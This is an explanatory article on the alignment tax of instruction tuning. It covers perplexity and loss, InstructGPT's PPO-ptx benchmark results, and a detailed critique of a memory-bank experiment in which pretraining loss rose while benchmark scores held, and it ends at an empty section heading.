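# The Alignment Tax of Instruction Tuning: Why Pretraining Loss Can Rise While Benchmark Scores Hold

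## Instruction tuning, pretraining loss and the alignment tax

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it on an enormous collection of ordinary writing, most of it from the web, in a stage called pretraining. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's base model GPT-3 in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, and it produced more writing assignments. Instruction tuning trains a base model further on requests paired with good answers, so that it responds to a request instead of continuing the text.

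This further training can lead to what researchers call an alignment tax, a loss of capability that occurs when developers train a model to behave as they want. Instruction tuning usually makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, but its scores on knowledge tests may fall, stay the same or rise.

### Text prediction and its loss

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. The pretraining loss measures how well this works on held-out text, meaning text of the same kind as the pretraining data that the model never trained on. For a passage of T tokens it is

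L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

or, in words, the average negative log probability of each token given the tokens before it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 nats to the sum, and a token to which it gave one in a hundred adds 4.6.

Many papers instead report perplexity, the exponential of the loss, exp(L). A loss of 3 nats per token is a perplexity of about 20, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. A rise of 0.1 nats raises perplexity by about 10.5%, whatever the starting loss. Higher values are worse on both scales. The average weights every token equally, whether it is a comma or the year of a battle.

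### What instruction tuning optimises

Instruction tuning uses the same kind of loss on different text. Each training example contains a request x and an answer y, with special markers showing where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Developers usually compute the loss on the m tokens of the answer only:

L = −(1/m) Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

The model still receives the request as input, but the training loss excludes its predictions of the request. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives the usual reasons for this, which are that training a model to predict the user's question wastes part of the training signal and can lead it to memorise prompts.

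This objective does not measure how well the model predicts ordinary text such as web pages, but the updates change the same weights that make those predictions. Some rise in pretraining loss is therefore expected.

Instruction tuning is often only the first stage of post-training, which covers all training after pretraining. Later stages may include preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole answers and receives a numerical reward for each.

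### How a benchmark scores a model

Most tests of a model's knowledge are multiple-choice. In a common procedure, the evaluator puts the question into the model's input, computes the log probability the model assigns to each option, and takes the option with the highest value as the model's answer. Adding up the log probabilities of an option's tokens would penalize long options, so many evaluators, including Ouyang and colleagues, use the average per token. The score is the share of questions the model answers correctly.

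Raw accuracy flatters a weak model, because guessing earns something. With k options and an accuracy of a, the chance-corrected accuracy is

(k·a − 1)/(k − 1)

This is 0 for guessing, 1 for a perfect score and negative for worse than chance. The formula assumes that a model always answers a share s of the questions correctly and guesses evenly on the rest. Its accuracy is then a = s + (1 − s)/k, which can be solved for s to give the expression above. Real models do not guess evenly (some lean towards one answer), so s is a rescaled score and not a literal count of facts the model has learned.

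The correction for chance matters most when scores are close to chance. On a four-option test, a fall from 40% to 30% cuts the raw score by a quarter, but it cuts the corrected score by two thirds, from 0.20 to 0.07.

### Four meanings of "loss of capability"

When researchers say that a model has lost capability, they may mean that it predicts text worse or that it scores lower on tests. Either one counts as forgetting if forgetting means a measured drop in performance after further training, whatever the cause.

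They may also mean one of two explanations for such a fall. In suppression, the model still stores the knowledge but no longer uses it by default. In erasure, further training has degraded the stored knowledge. A better prompt or a little more training may bring back suppressed knowledge, but the model has to relearn erased knowledge.

A single measurement rarely shows which of these has happened. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) makes this point about accuracy, citing earlier experiments in which a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, restored performance that had seemed lost. By contrast, an appendix to *Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View* (2026) reports a model's average log-likelihood on a set of Wikipedia articles (the loss with its sign reversed) and takes any decrease to mean that the model is forgetting what it had learned.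 Most studies of forgetting in post-training also cover only a small fraction of the abilities that matter in use, according to *CapTrack* (2026), and most look at factual knowledge stored in the weights.

### From a general cost to a drop on benchmarks

"Alignment tax" originally meant any disadvantage of building an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. LessWrong's *alignment tax*, an entry on a forum where much of this discussion took place, includes extra developer time and computing power as well as weaker performance.

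By the end of 2021, researchers were measuring the performance part of the alignment tax. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) compared models with and without a long prompt that set up a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. With the prompt in front of the problem, small models did significantly worse, while models of 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On Lambada, a language benchmark, the prompt slightly lowered scores at every size. A prompt changes no weights, so these drops came from the added text and not from erased knowledge.

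InstructGPT established the term "alignment tax" in the machine-learning literature. To train GPT-3 to follow instructions, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned it on demonstrations written by hired labelers, trained a reward model on the labelers' rankings of outputs, and then used the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO to raise the reward. Labelers preferred the resulting 175-billion-parameter model to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. But PPO on its own made the model worse at several public benchmarks, which the team called an alignment tax. They worried that such a tax would give people a reason to use the unaligned model.

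Their remedy, PPO-ptx, mixes pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. It maximises

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

π is the model in training, x is a customer's prompt, y is the model's answer and r is its reward. The term with β penalises drift from the supervised model π₀. The log ratio in that term, averaged over the model's own answers, is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The last term, which is new, rewards the model for giving high probability to pretraining text z. Apart from a scaling by length, it is the pretraining loss with its sign reversed. The team set γ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement-learning episode. Mixing pretraining text into later training is a form of replay.

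The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension and are scored by F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer. BLEU compares a translation with a reference translation. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most sensible of four continuations. The prompt included worked examples in the few-shot tests but not in the zero-shot tests.

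| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised only | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, zero-shot (F1) | 64.30 | 57.67 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| SQuADv2, few-shot (F1) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP, zero-shot (F1) | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| DROP, few-shot (F1) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English, zero-shot (BLEU) | 38.92 | 36.90 | 24.16 | 34.28 |
| French to English, few-shot (BLEU) | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
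| HellaSwag, zero-shot (accuracy, %) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag, few-shot (accuracy, %) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

With worked examples in the prompt, PPO alone lowered scores by almost 18 points on SQuADv2 and more than 13 on translation. Adding pretraining text to the training (PPO-ptx) returned SQuADv2 to GPT-3's level and raised HellaSwag above it. Translation remained about three points below GPT-3, and DROP about two. Ouyang and colleagues list SQuADv2 among the tests where PPO-ptx still lags, but that is true only of the zero-shot scores.

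The supervised model, trained only on demonstrations, also fell on most of these tests, so reinforcement learning was not the only cause. (The PPO runs began from a separate model, trained for fewer passes and with 10% pretraining data, so the columns are not successive stages of one model.) On DROP, the supervised model scored nearly 12 points below GPT-3 without examples but slightly above it with four worked examples in the prompt. Four examples can show a model what form of answer the test expects, but they can hardly teach it to read, so most of that fall looks like suppression. Translation showed the opposite pattern, with the supervised model's deficit growing from two points to almost five when the prompt contained examples.

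The regressions that made the term "alignment tax" famous are mostly declines in how well a model works with text it is given, so they provide little evidence about stored facts. SQuADv2 and DROP supply the passage that contains the answer, and translation is a skill.

On the smallest model, the team tried raising β instead of using pretraining text, to keep the model closer to the old one on customers' prompts. Even at 100 times the default β, the regressions elsewhere remained, and the reward dropped significantly. The team also varied the amount of pretraining text. With four examples per episode, the loss on pretraining text often rose during training, and the team chose eight as a compromise between this loss and training time.

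### What the term means now

Jan Leike, one of the leaders of the InstructGPT team, later distinguished three kinds of tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a regression against an unaligned baseline, a development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, and a time-to-deployment tax is the time alignment adds before release. Leike also proposed measuring a performance tax by the extra computing power the aligned model needs to match the baseline. If it must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. The tax is negative when alignment training improves a score.

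Most recent papers keep only the performance part, and many reduce it to one number. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in score on a general evaluation suite after safety training. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, use the drop in mean score over a set of benchmarks and call the same quantity catastrophic forgetting. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, report a "safety tax" of at most four percentage points, averaged over seven benchmarks. Their models, however, had the alignment material in the pretraining data and differed from one another from the start, so the gap is a real performance deficit that could arise without any model forgetting anything.

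An average can also hide which tasks got worse. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), preference training of one 4-billion-parameter model changed its information extraction score by no more than five points, slightly reduced performance on a task with JSON output and badly damaged performance on a routing task. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) broadens "alignment tax" to include poorer calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) and a narrower range of outputs. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) instead uses the term for the effect that steering one of a model's values has on its other values.

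Roitman's usage differs in a way that matters more here. Roitman uses "alignment tax" for suppression, an expected trade-off in which the knowledge survives but is harder to trigger, and "catastrophic forgetting" for erasure, in which training overwrites the weights that held the knowledge. The distinction is useful, but with these definitions a researcher would have to know the cause of a lower score before naming it. In what follows, "alignment tax" means any loss of capability from training a model to behave as wanted, and suppression and erasure are separate claims about why the loss happened.

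Roitman also offers two tests for telling erasure from suppression. A jump in perplexity on pretraining text indicates erasure, and stable perplexity indicates suppression. If a few examples in the prompt bring the ability back, that also indicates suppression. The tests could disagree about a model that predicts web text much worse than before but still answers correctly once it has seen some examples. The perplexity test is the doubtful one, because it treats a change in text prediction as evidence about stored knowledge. In *Mixture of Chapters*, Tibrewal, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared two models after instruction tuning, and the one with the higher loss on pretraining text had kept its benchmark scores better. This leaves open whether a model has lost any knowledge when its loss on ordinary text rises.

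## An experiment in which pretraining loss and benchmark scores parted

Tibrewal and colleagues compared a small language model that has a separate trained memory with an ordinary model that needs about as much computation. Before instruction tuning, the memory model was better at predicting web text. After tuning, it had the higher pretraining loss, but its benchmark scores were better preserved. The team's explanation is that the memory preserved facts while the rest of the model adapted to conversation.

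### How the memory works

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, is a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step lets each token's vector take in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. An ordinary model can store facts only in the weights of these layers. Tibrewal and colleagues kept a 16-layer stack as the backbone and added a memory bank of 262,208 vectors, each with 768 numbers. The vectors start out random, and pretraining adjusts them together with all the other weights, so a vector need not correspond to a particular fact.

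Four of the 16 layers read from this one bank by cross-attention, a form of attention in which tokens look up vectors that are not part of the text. With H for the token vectors and M for the bank, the layer computes

Q = Norm(H) W_Q,  K = M W_K,  V = M W_V

H′ = H + softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Each row of Q is one token's query, and each row of K is the key of one memory vector. The layer divides the matches between a query and the keys by √d, where d is the length of a query, to keep them in a workable range. The softmax then turns them into weights that add up to 1. The layer uses these weights to average the rows of V and adds the result to the token's vector.

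Comparing every token with all 262,208 vectors would take a lot of computation, so the team divided the bank into 4,097 chapters of 64 vectors. A small component called a router averages the token vectors of the whole sequence, uses that average to score the chapters, and picks the 64 with the highest scores. One more chapter is always included. Each memory layer therefore reads 65 × 64 = 4,160 vectors, about 1.6% of the bank, and every token in the sequence uses the same selection.

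### The baseline and the training

The baseline is a dense model (one without a memory bank) with 24 layers of the same kind. It has a slight advantage in computation, using about 0.496 trillion arithmetic operations to make its predictions on a sequence of 1,024 tokens, against 0.459 trillion for the memory model. But it has only 203 million parameters, while the memory model has 371 million, with 148 million in the backbone, 201 million in the bank, and 22 million in the routers and the matrices that read the bank. The team also pretrained the 16-layer backbone without memory.

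Pretraining used 9.6 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. For instruction tuning, the team made two passes through UltraChat 200k, a filtered set of dialogues generated by ChatGPT, with 230 million tokens. They call this amount of tuning relatively heavy for models of this size. They also raised the maximum sequence length from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, was 3 × 10⁻⁵ for the backbone, half that for the routers and reading matrices, and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the bank.

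### What happened to loss and scores

The next table gives the loss on held-out web text in nats per token, with the perplexity in brackets.

| Model | After pretraining | After instruction tuning | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense baseline | 2.86 (17.5) | 3.0574 (21.3) | 0.20 |
| Memory model | 2.79 (16.3) | 3.2024 (24.6) | 0.41 |

The memory model's loss rose about twice as much as the baseline's, going from 0.07 nats lower to about 0.15 nats higher. Its perplexity rose 51%, compared with 22% for the baseline.

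The team tested both models on four benchmarks. MMLU has exam questions from dozens of subjects, ARC-Challenge has school science questions, OpenBookQA has elementary science questions, and BoolQ consists of yes/no questions about a passage. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Baseline before | Baseline after | Change | Memory model before | Memory model after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
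| MMLU | 26.90 | 25.91 | −0.99 | 27.87 | 27.52 | −0.35 |
| ARC-Challenge | 31.77 | 25.08 | −6.69 | 31.44 | 28.76 | −2.68 |
| BoolQ | 57.13 | 50.89 | −6.24 | 61.87 | 62.11 | +0.24 |
| OpenBookQA | 36.20 | 34.20 | −2.00 | 37.40 | 35.40 | −2.00 |

The large differences are on ARC-Challenge and BoolQ. On OpenBookQA the two models lost exactly the same amount.

The team then repeated the tuning with the bank's vectors frozen and with the bank learning as fast as the backbone. In the main setting, the bank learns more slowly than the backbone.

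| Bank during tuning | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | BoolQ | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 27.54 | 28.43 | 62.14 | 35.40 |
| Slow (main setting) | 27.52 | 28.76 | 62.11 | 35.40 |
| Same rate as backbone | 27.53 | 29.43 | 62.11 | 34.80 |

The scores hardly differ, and the three curves of loss on held-out UltraChat dialogues lie almost on top of one another. (The team labels the slow rate as a tenth of the backbone's, but the rates they list make it a sixth.)

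Tibrewal and colleagues read these results as consistent with a "division of labor between backbone adaptation and memory anchoring". In this interpretation, the backbone adapted more to conversation than the baseline did, which made it worse at web text, while the bank preserved the facts, which protected the test scores. They suggest this explanation but don't claim to have demonstrated it. It requires that the memory model adapted more, that its remaining test performance reflects facts, and that those facts are in the bank.

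### How much the test scores can show

All of these scores are low. The baseline's chance-corrected ARC-Challenge score falls from 9.0% to 0.1%, and the memory model's falls from 8.6% to 5.0%. The baseline thus loses nearly all of its small margin above guessing. On MMLU, both models' corrected scores stay below 4%.

Small models often score near chance on these tests. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained models of 14 to 410 million parameters on about 300 billion tokens each, and none did better than random on ARC-Challenge. Scores also depend on the question format. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens. These averaged 25.9% on MMLU when they had to pick an option's letter, and 37.5% when the evaluators compared the probabilities of the options'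 full text. Tibrewal and colleagues do not state which format they used, and their models are much smaller and were trained on much less text.

The ARC-Challenge result also rests on few questions. The benchmark has a development set of 299 questions and a test set of 1,172 (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018, *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*). *Mixture of Chapters* almost certainly used the development set, because all seven of its ARC-Challenge scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 299, and six of them cannot be whole numbers out of 1,172. The baseline fell from 95 correct answers to 75, about the number expected from guessing, and the memory model fell from 94 to 86.

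For a score a on N questions, the standard error from the choice of questions is

√(a(1 − a)/N)

For a score of 28.76% on 299 questions, the standard error is 2.6 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 5 points either way. After tuning, the memory model led by 3.7 points, or 11 questions. Its 86 correct answers are only 1.5 standard errors above what guessing would give, so it is unclear whether the model still beats chance.

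These figures treat each score separately, even though both models answered the same questions before and after tuning. A question-by-question comparison could be more precise, but it needs the individual answers. If, for example, tuning the baseline turned 50 right answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right, the net loss of 20 would have a standard error of about 9 questions. If a similar number of answers changed in the memory model, the 12-question difference between the two declines would have a standard error of about 13. If far fewer answers changed, the same difference would be much stronger evidence.

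ARC-Challenge contains only questions that a search program and a word-association program both got wrong. A model that relies on similar shallow associations can therefore score below the 25% expected from guessing, and a model that scores exactly 25% may not be guessing.

BoolQ has about 3,200 validation questions, so its standard error is under one point and the baseline's fall of 6.24 points is too large to be explained by the choice of questions. But Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *BoolQ*, report that always giving the more common answer, "yes", scores 62.17% on the validation set. The three tuned memory models scored between 62.11% and 62.14%, within about two questions of that figure. Answering "yes" to every question, or almost every question, would produce these scores.

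A shift in how readily a model says "yes" could in fact account for every BoolQ score in the experiment. If a model ignores the question and answers "yes" a share q of the time, its expected accuracy is

0.6217q + 0.3783(1 − q)

The baseline's accuracy of 57.13% before tuning corresponds to answering "yes" 79% of the time, and its 50.89% after tuning corresponds to 54%. The memory model's 61.87% corresponds to 99%. Accuracy alone cannot show whether the models answered this way, but it is plausible because no model in the experiment beat always answering "yes". In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of up to a billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens, and BoolQ was the only one of ten tests on which the models' performance remained trivial.

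BoolQ is also a poor test of whether a memory bank preserves facts. Every question comes with a Wikipedia paragraph that contains the answer, so the task is mainly reading comprehension. Clark and colleagues sorted the questions by the kind of inference needed, and only 8.5% required connecting the passage to outside knowledge.

OpenBookQA is a better test of retention than ARC-Challenge or MMLU, because both models stayed further above guessing on it. Its scores are all multiples of 0.2 points, as they would be on a set of 500 questions, and each model got ten fewer right after tuning. The memory model therefore shows no sign of better retention there, though the MMLU results hint at it. If the team used all 14,042 MMLU questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.4 points, and the memory model's 1.6-point lead after tuning is probably real for these two models. However, it already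 led by almost a point before tuning, and its score fell by only 0.64 points less than the other model's, which is within the error.

### One run of each model

Sampling error covers only the choice of questions. Scores would also differ somewhat if the model were pretrained again with different random starting weights or a different order of text. Tibrewal and colleagues report one pretraining run per design. Magnusson and colleagues found that, for some choices of training data, scores from repeated runs of a billion-parameter model can have a standard deviation as high as two points on most tasks. Scores also depend on when a run stops. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that ARC-Challenge scores ranged over 1.7 points across the last 30 saved versions of billion-parameter models.

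The three tuned memory models are the closest thing to repeated runs. They got 85, 86 and 88 ARC-Challenge questions right, which suggests that the tuning stage is fairly reproducible, but all three started from the same pretrained model. The backbone without memory gives another indication of the noise. After pretraining, it had the worst loss of the three designs (2.92) but the best ARC-Challenge score (33.11%), five questions ahead of the memory model.

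A finer measure than accuracy would have helped. Madaan and colleagues compared accuracy with the probability that a model gives to its answer, dividing each measure's mean by its standard deviation across their ten runs. On ARC-Challenge this ratio was 46 for accuracy and 382 for probability. Published answer probabilities for the two tuned models could resolve much of the uncertainty that remains with only 299 right-or-wrong marks.

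### Did the memory model adapt more?

The web-text losses do not have this problem because they average over many individual predictions. The experiment's firmest result is that the memory model's loss rose more. It is less certain that the loss rose because the model had moved further towards the instruction-tuning objective.

Comparing the loss of both tuned models on held-out UltraChat dialogues would give direct evidence of greater adaptation. Tibrewal and colleagues plot this loss only for the three memory variants and give no figure for the baseline. They also don't test how well either model follows instructions. Greater adaptation is therefore an inference from the web-text loss, which can rise because a model has become better at dialogue but can also rise without any gain elsewhere.

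### What the frozen bank shows

In the frozen setting, tuning could not erase anything from the bank because its vectors stayed as pretraining had left them. The scores matched those in the main setting, so reaching them did not require changing the bank further. The team points out that freezing the bank saves memory during training.

The result gives less support to the idea of anchoring. If facts survived because the bank stayed still, letting it change at the backbone's rate should have done some harm, but it did none that could be measured. The bank may barely have moved even then, because the "equal" rate was only a twentieth of the bank's learning rate in pretraining and each sequence reaches a small part of the bank. The team does not report how far the vectors moved.

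Freezing the bank still leaves other parts of the memory trainable. The layers multiply the bank by W_K and W_V to compute keys and values, and tuning continued to adjust those matrices, the query matrix and the routers in all three settings. The same stored vectors could therefore yield different information after tuning. The team also reports only one web-text loss for the tuned memory model. If the loss rose just as much with a frozen bank, the cause would have to be in the weights that select, read and use the stored vectors.

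None of the three settings shows that the bank contains the facts behind the test scores. Showing this would require removing or scrambling parts of the bank and seeing which answers change. The team lists such interventions as future work, and similar experiments on other memory designs have gone further.

### Other possible explanations

Several other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. They are conjectures, and the experiment did not test them.

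The routers may have drifted. A router chooses chapters based on an average of the backbone's token vectors, and tuning on dialogue changes both those vectors and the router's weights. The router might then choose different chapters for web text than it did during pretraining, which would give the backbone unfamiliar vectors and raise the loss on web text even though the bank was intact. The queries could drift in the same way within a correctly chosen chapter. The dense baseline has neither weakness. In either case, the extra loss would come from failing to reach stored information, which would be suppressed rather than erased. It would not show that the backbone had adapted better to dialogue.

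The doubled sequence length might contribute to this. Both models processed longer sequences, but only the memory model selects chapters once for the whole sequence, so at 2,048 tokens its 64 chapters have to cover twice as much text. The team does not say whether the sequences it used to measure web-text loss after tuning were 1,024 or 2,048 tokens long.

The router also complicates the loss figures because it can leak information about later tokens. A language model should predict each token only from earlier ones, but this router chooses chapters by averaging over the whole sequence, including tokens the model has yet to predict. Choosing 64 of 4,096 chapters can convey at most about 327 nats, or 0.32 nats per token at each memory layer for a sequence of 1,024 tokens. The real leak is probably far smaller, since an average of token vectors mostly reflects the general topic. But the memory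 model led by only 0.07 nats after pretraining, and some of that lead may have come from the leak. If tuning disrupted the leak, the memory model would have lost an advantage that the baseline never had.

The better test scores may also have an ordinary cause. The memory model has 83% more parameters and fewer layers than the baseline, and either difference could affect how much it forgets, whether or not the bank stores facts. The team did not report results from tuning the backbone without memory, which would have helped separate the effect of the bank from that of depth.

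The learning rate is another possible explanation. The routers and reading matrices learned at half the backbone's rate, so part of the memory model was trained more gently than any part of the baseline. The results with an equal rate rule out bank speed as the explanation, but the other settings could still be responsible. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports an experiment on a Llama model in which changing only the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples per update) turned a 33-point drop in earlier capabilities into a gain of 0.55 points. The model also learned the new task better. Tibrewal and colleagues list a single backbone learning rate for tuning and report no search over others, so the baseline might also have kept its scores with gentler training.

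## Why text-prediction loss and answer accuracy can move apart

In Tibrewal and colleagues' experiment, the model whose web-text loss rose more also kept more of its test scores. This can happen in any language model because the loss depends on the probability the model gives to every token of a text, while a multiple-choice score depends only on which option the model ranks highest.

Researchers often use one measure in place of the other. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (Bethune, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) uses pretraining loss as a proxy for a model's general knowledge and measures forgetting by how much that loss rises. The definitions of the two measures show where this proxy works and where it fails.

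### Entropy and excess loss

Suppose that, after some passage, the next token in human writing follows the distribution p and the model predicts the distribution q. The expected loss at that position is

−Σ p(w) log q(w) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) = −Σ p(w) log p(w) is the entropy of the text. Even a perfect predictor has this much loss, because a writer could reasonably have chosen other words. KL(p‖q) = Σ p(w) log( p(w)/q(w) ) is the KL divergence from the text to the model, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, call it excess entropy and argue that it reflects a model's misunderstandings. They use an old example in which city councilmen refuse some demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. People are certain that "they" means the councilmen, so the answer to "Who feared violence?"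 has an entropy of zero. A model that gives each group a probability of one half has a loss of log 2, or 0.69 nats, all of which is excess entropy.

As Arora and Goyal point out, nobody can compute the excess from a text alone, because the measured loss is only the sum of the two parts. A formula fitted to DeepMind's Chinchilla models gives a rough idea of their sizes. For N parameters and D training tokens, it predicts a loss of

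L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where 1.69 nats is the estimated entropy of the text. With the parameters and training tokens of Tibrewal and colleagues' dense baseline, the formula gives 2.96 nats, and the team measured 2.86. The constants depend on the text and on how a model divides it into tokens, so the formula is only a rough guide here. Still, it suggests that more than one nat of the baseline's loss was excess before any tuning.

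A change in loss is easier to interpret than its absolute level. Tuning changes the model but not the held-out text, so the text's entropy stays the same and the whole rise in loss is a rise in KL(p‖q). The memory model's extra 0.41 nats therefore reflect a worse fit to web text.

### What instruction tuning leaves unconstrained

The instruction-tuning loss also splits into the entropy of the reference answers and the KL divergence from those answers to the model. Training can lower only the divergence, and only for text that follows a request. The loss does not include the model's predictions on ordinary web text, so two models could have the same instruction-tuning loss and very different losses on that text.

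Tuning changes the model's predictions on text outside the tuning data, because they depend on the same weights, and the objective doesn't favour solutions that keep these changes small. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) illustrates this with a task in which a network labels handwritten digits, and any even digit counts as a correct label for an even one. Many output distributions solve the task perfectly. Supervised training moves the network towards whichever distribution the labels follow, even if another solution is closer to what the network predicted before.

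A developer who wants to limit the side effects of fine-tuning has to add a term to the training objective. Replay does this by mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data. Bethune and colleagues write the resulting objective as (1 − p) times the fine-tuning loss plus p times the pretraining loss, where p is the share of training examples that are pretraining text. Another option is to penalize the KL divergence between the tuned model and the base model. In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, a 2024 paper on including prompts in the training loss, such a penalty raised the score on standard language tasks from 45.54 to 49.31 after tuning on the Dolly instruction set, but it substantially harmed open-ended writing.

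### Sharpening raises the loss and keeps the ranking

Suppose three words can come next and a base model assigns each its true probability. Tuning then makes the model overconfident, represented here by squaring each probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

| | True probability and base model | After squaring |
|---|---|---|
| Word A | 0.70 | 0.907 |
| Word B | 0.20 | 0.074 |
| Word C | 0.10 | 0.019 |
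| Expected loss (nats) | 0.802 | 0.987 |

The loss rises by 0.19 nats, almost as much as it did for the dense baseline in Tibrewal and colleagues' experiment. Raising the probabilities to the power 2.6 instead of 2 would increase the loss by 0.40 nats, about as much as it rose for the memory model. In both cases A is still more probable than B, and B more probable than C, so a test that takes the most probable option gives the same result as before. No knowledge is lost either, since taking square roots and rescaling recovers the original probabilities exactly.

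Raising probabilities to a power β and rescaling them is temperature scaling, the usual control for how random a chatbot's output is. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that this never changes the order of the options and that a larger β always lowers the entropy of the prediction. They also show that the loss on a fixed set of examples is a convex function of β, so the best value is easy to find. An evaluator could therefore check any tuned model by choosing the β that minimises its loss on web text. Any remaining rise in loss would have a cause other than uniform sharpening.

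The guarantee covers one-token answers, such as an option's letter. For longer answers, the rescaling differs from position to position and can change how the answers rank. Suppose option A's two tokens have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9, for a product of 0.18, and option B's have 0.3 and 0.5, for a product of 0.15. If each second token has only one competitor, squaring the probabilities and renormalizing them at every step puts B ahead of A.

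Released models show something close to sharpening. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They measured entropy over the answer options on a scale from 0 (certain) to 1 (all options equally likely). On MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.8% before tuning and 71.7% after, while its entropy fell from 0.430 to 0.131. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 4.4 to 21.3 points. Mistral-7B went from 59.6% to 59.7% while its entropy halved. Tuning did more than sharpen Mistral's answers, since its score on a test of commonsense knowledge rose by almost 12 points. These entropies describe answers to questions, so they don't show how much of a rise in web-text loss comes from overconfidence.

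Greater confidence can even outweigh a gain in accuracy. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, consider a model that makes two-way choices with accuracy a and always gives its choice the probability c. Its loss is

−a log c − (1 − a) log(1 − c)

A model that answers two-choice questions with 70% accuracy and 70% confidence has an average loss of 0.61 nats. If its confidence rises to 95%, its accuracy has to reach 81% to keep the loss the same. An underconfident model's loss can fall even when its accuracy drops. For example, a model that goes from 90% accuracy at 60% confidence to 77% accuracy at 80% confidence has a slightly lower loss.

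The same team trained a small transformer to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 steps. On strings of up to 16 bits, which were the lengths used in training, the correlation between loss and score was −0.94, so a lower loss went with a better score. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the copy with the best score had one of the highest losses.

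### Rare facts barely affect the average

A model can also lose facts while its average loss stays nearly constant. Suppose one token in 1,000 depends on a specific fact, such as the year of a battle, and tuning lowers the model's probability for that token from 0.9 to 0.01. The loss on that token rises by log(0.9/0.01), or 4.5 nats. Averaged over all 1,000 tokens, the rise is 0.0045 nats, which raises perplexity by less than half a percent. A very slight drop in loss on each of the other 999 tokens would cancel the rise.

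Veličković and colleagues prove a stronger version for the task of copying a string of bits. If a transformer of a common type copies some endlessly long string with complete certainty, there are other strings that it copies wrongly even though its average loss on them approaches zero. Their proof changes one bit of the string. If the string is long enough, this change hardly affects the model's predictions, so the model still writes the original bit and gets the copy wrong. The loss from that one error has an upper limit, so its contribution to the average approaches zero as the string gets longer.

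Common words account for much of the loss on ordinary text. Each occurrence adds little, but they occur very often. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of text prediction, reports that about 5% of the entries in a model's vocabulary account for roughly half of the total loss. Individual names and dates are rare, so how well a model predicts any one of them hardly affects the total. *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (2024) found a similar effect when models learned new documents. Their accuracy on questions about the documents kept improving until perplexity on the documents was close to one, so the last small reductions in loss still mattered for learning facts.

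The same arithmetic limits how much of a large rise could come from forgotten facts. A token whose probability falls from 0.9 to 0.01 adds 4.5 nats of loss, so a rise of 0.20 nats per token would require such a fall in about one token in 23, and a rise of 0.41 would require one in 11. Web pages are unlikely to contain that many facts that a small model predicts with 90% confidence. Rises of this size therefore point to a broad change in how the model predicts text, though it could also have lost some facts.

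### A changed guess about the document is too cheap

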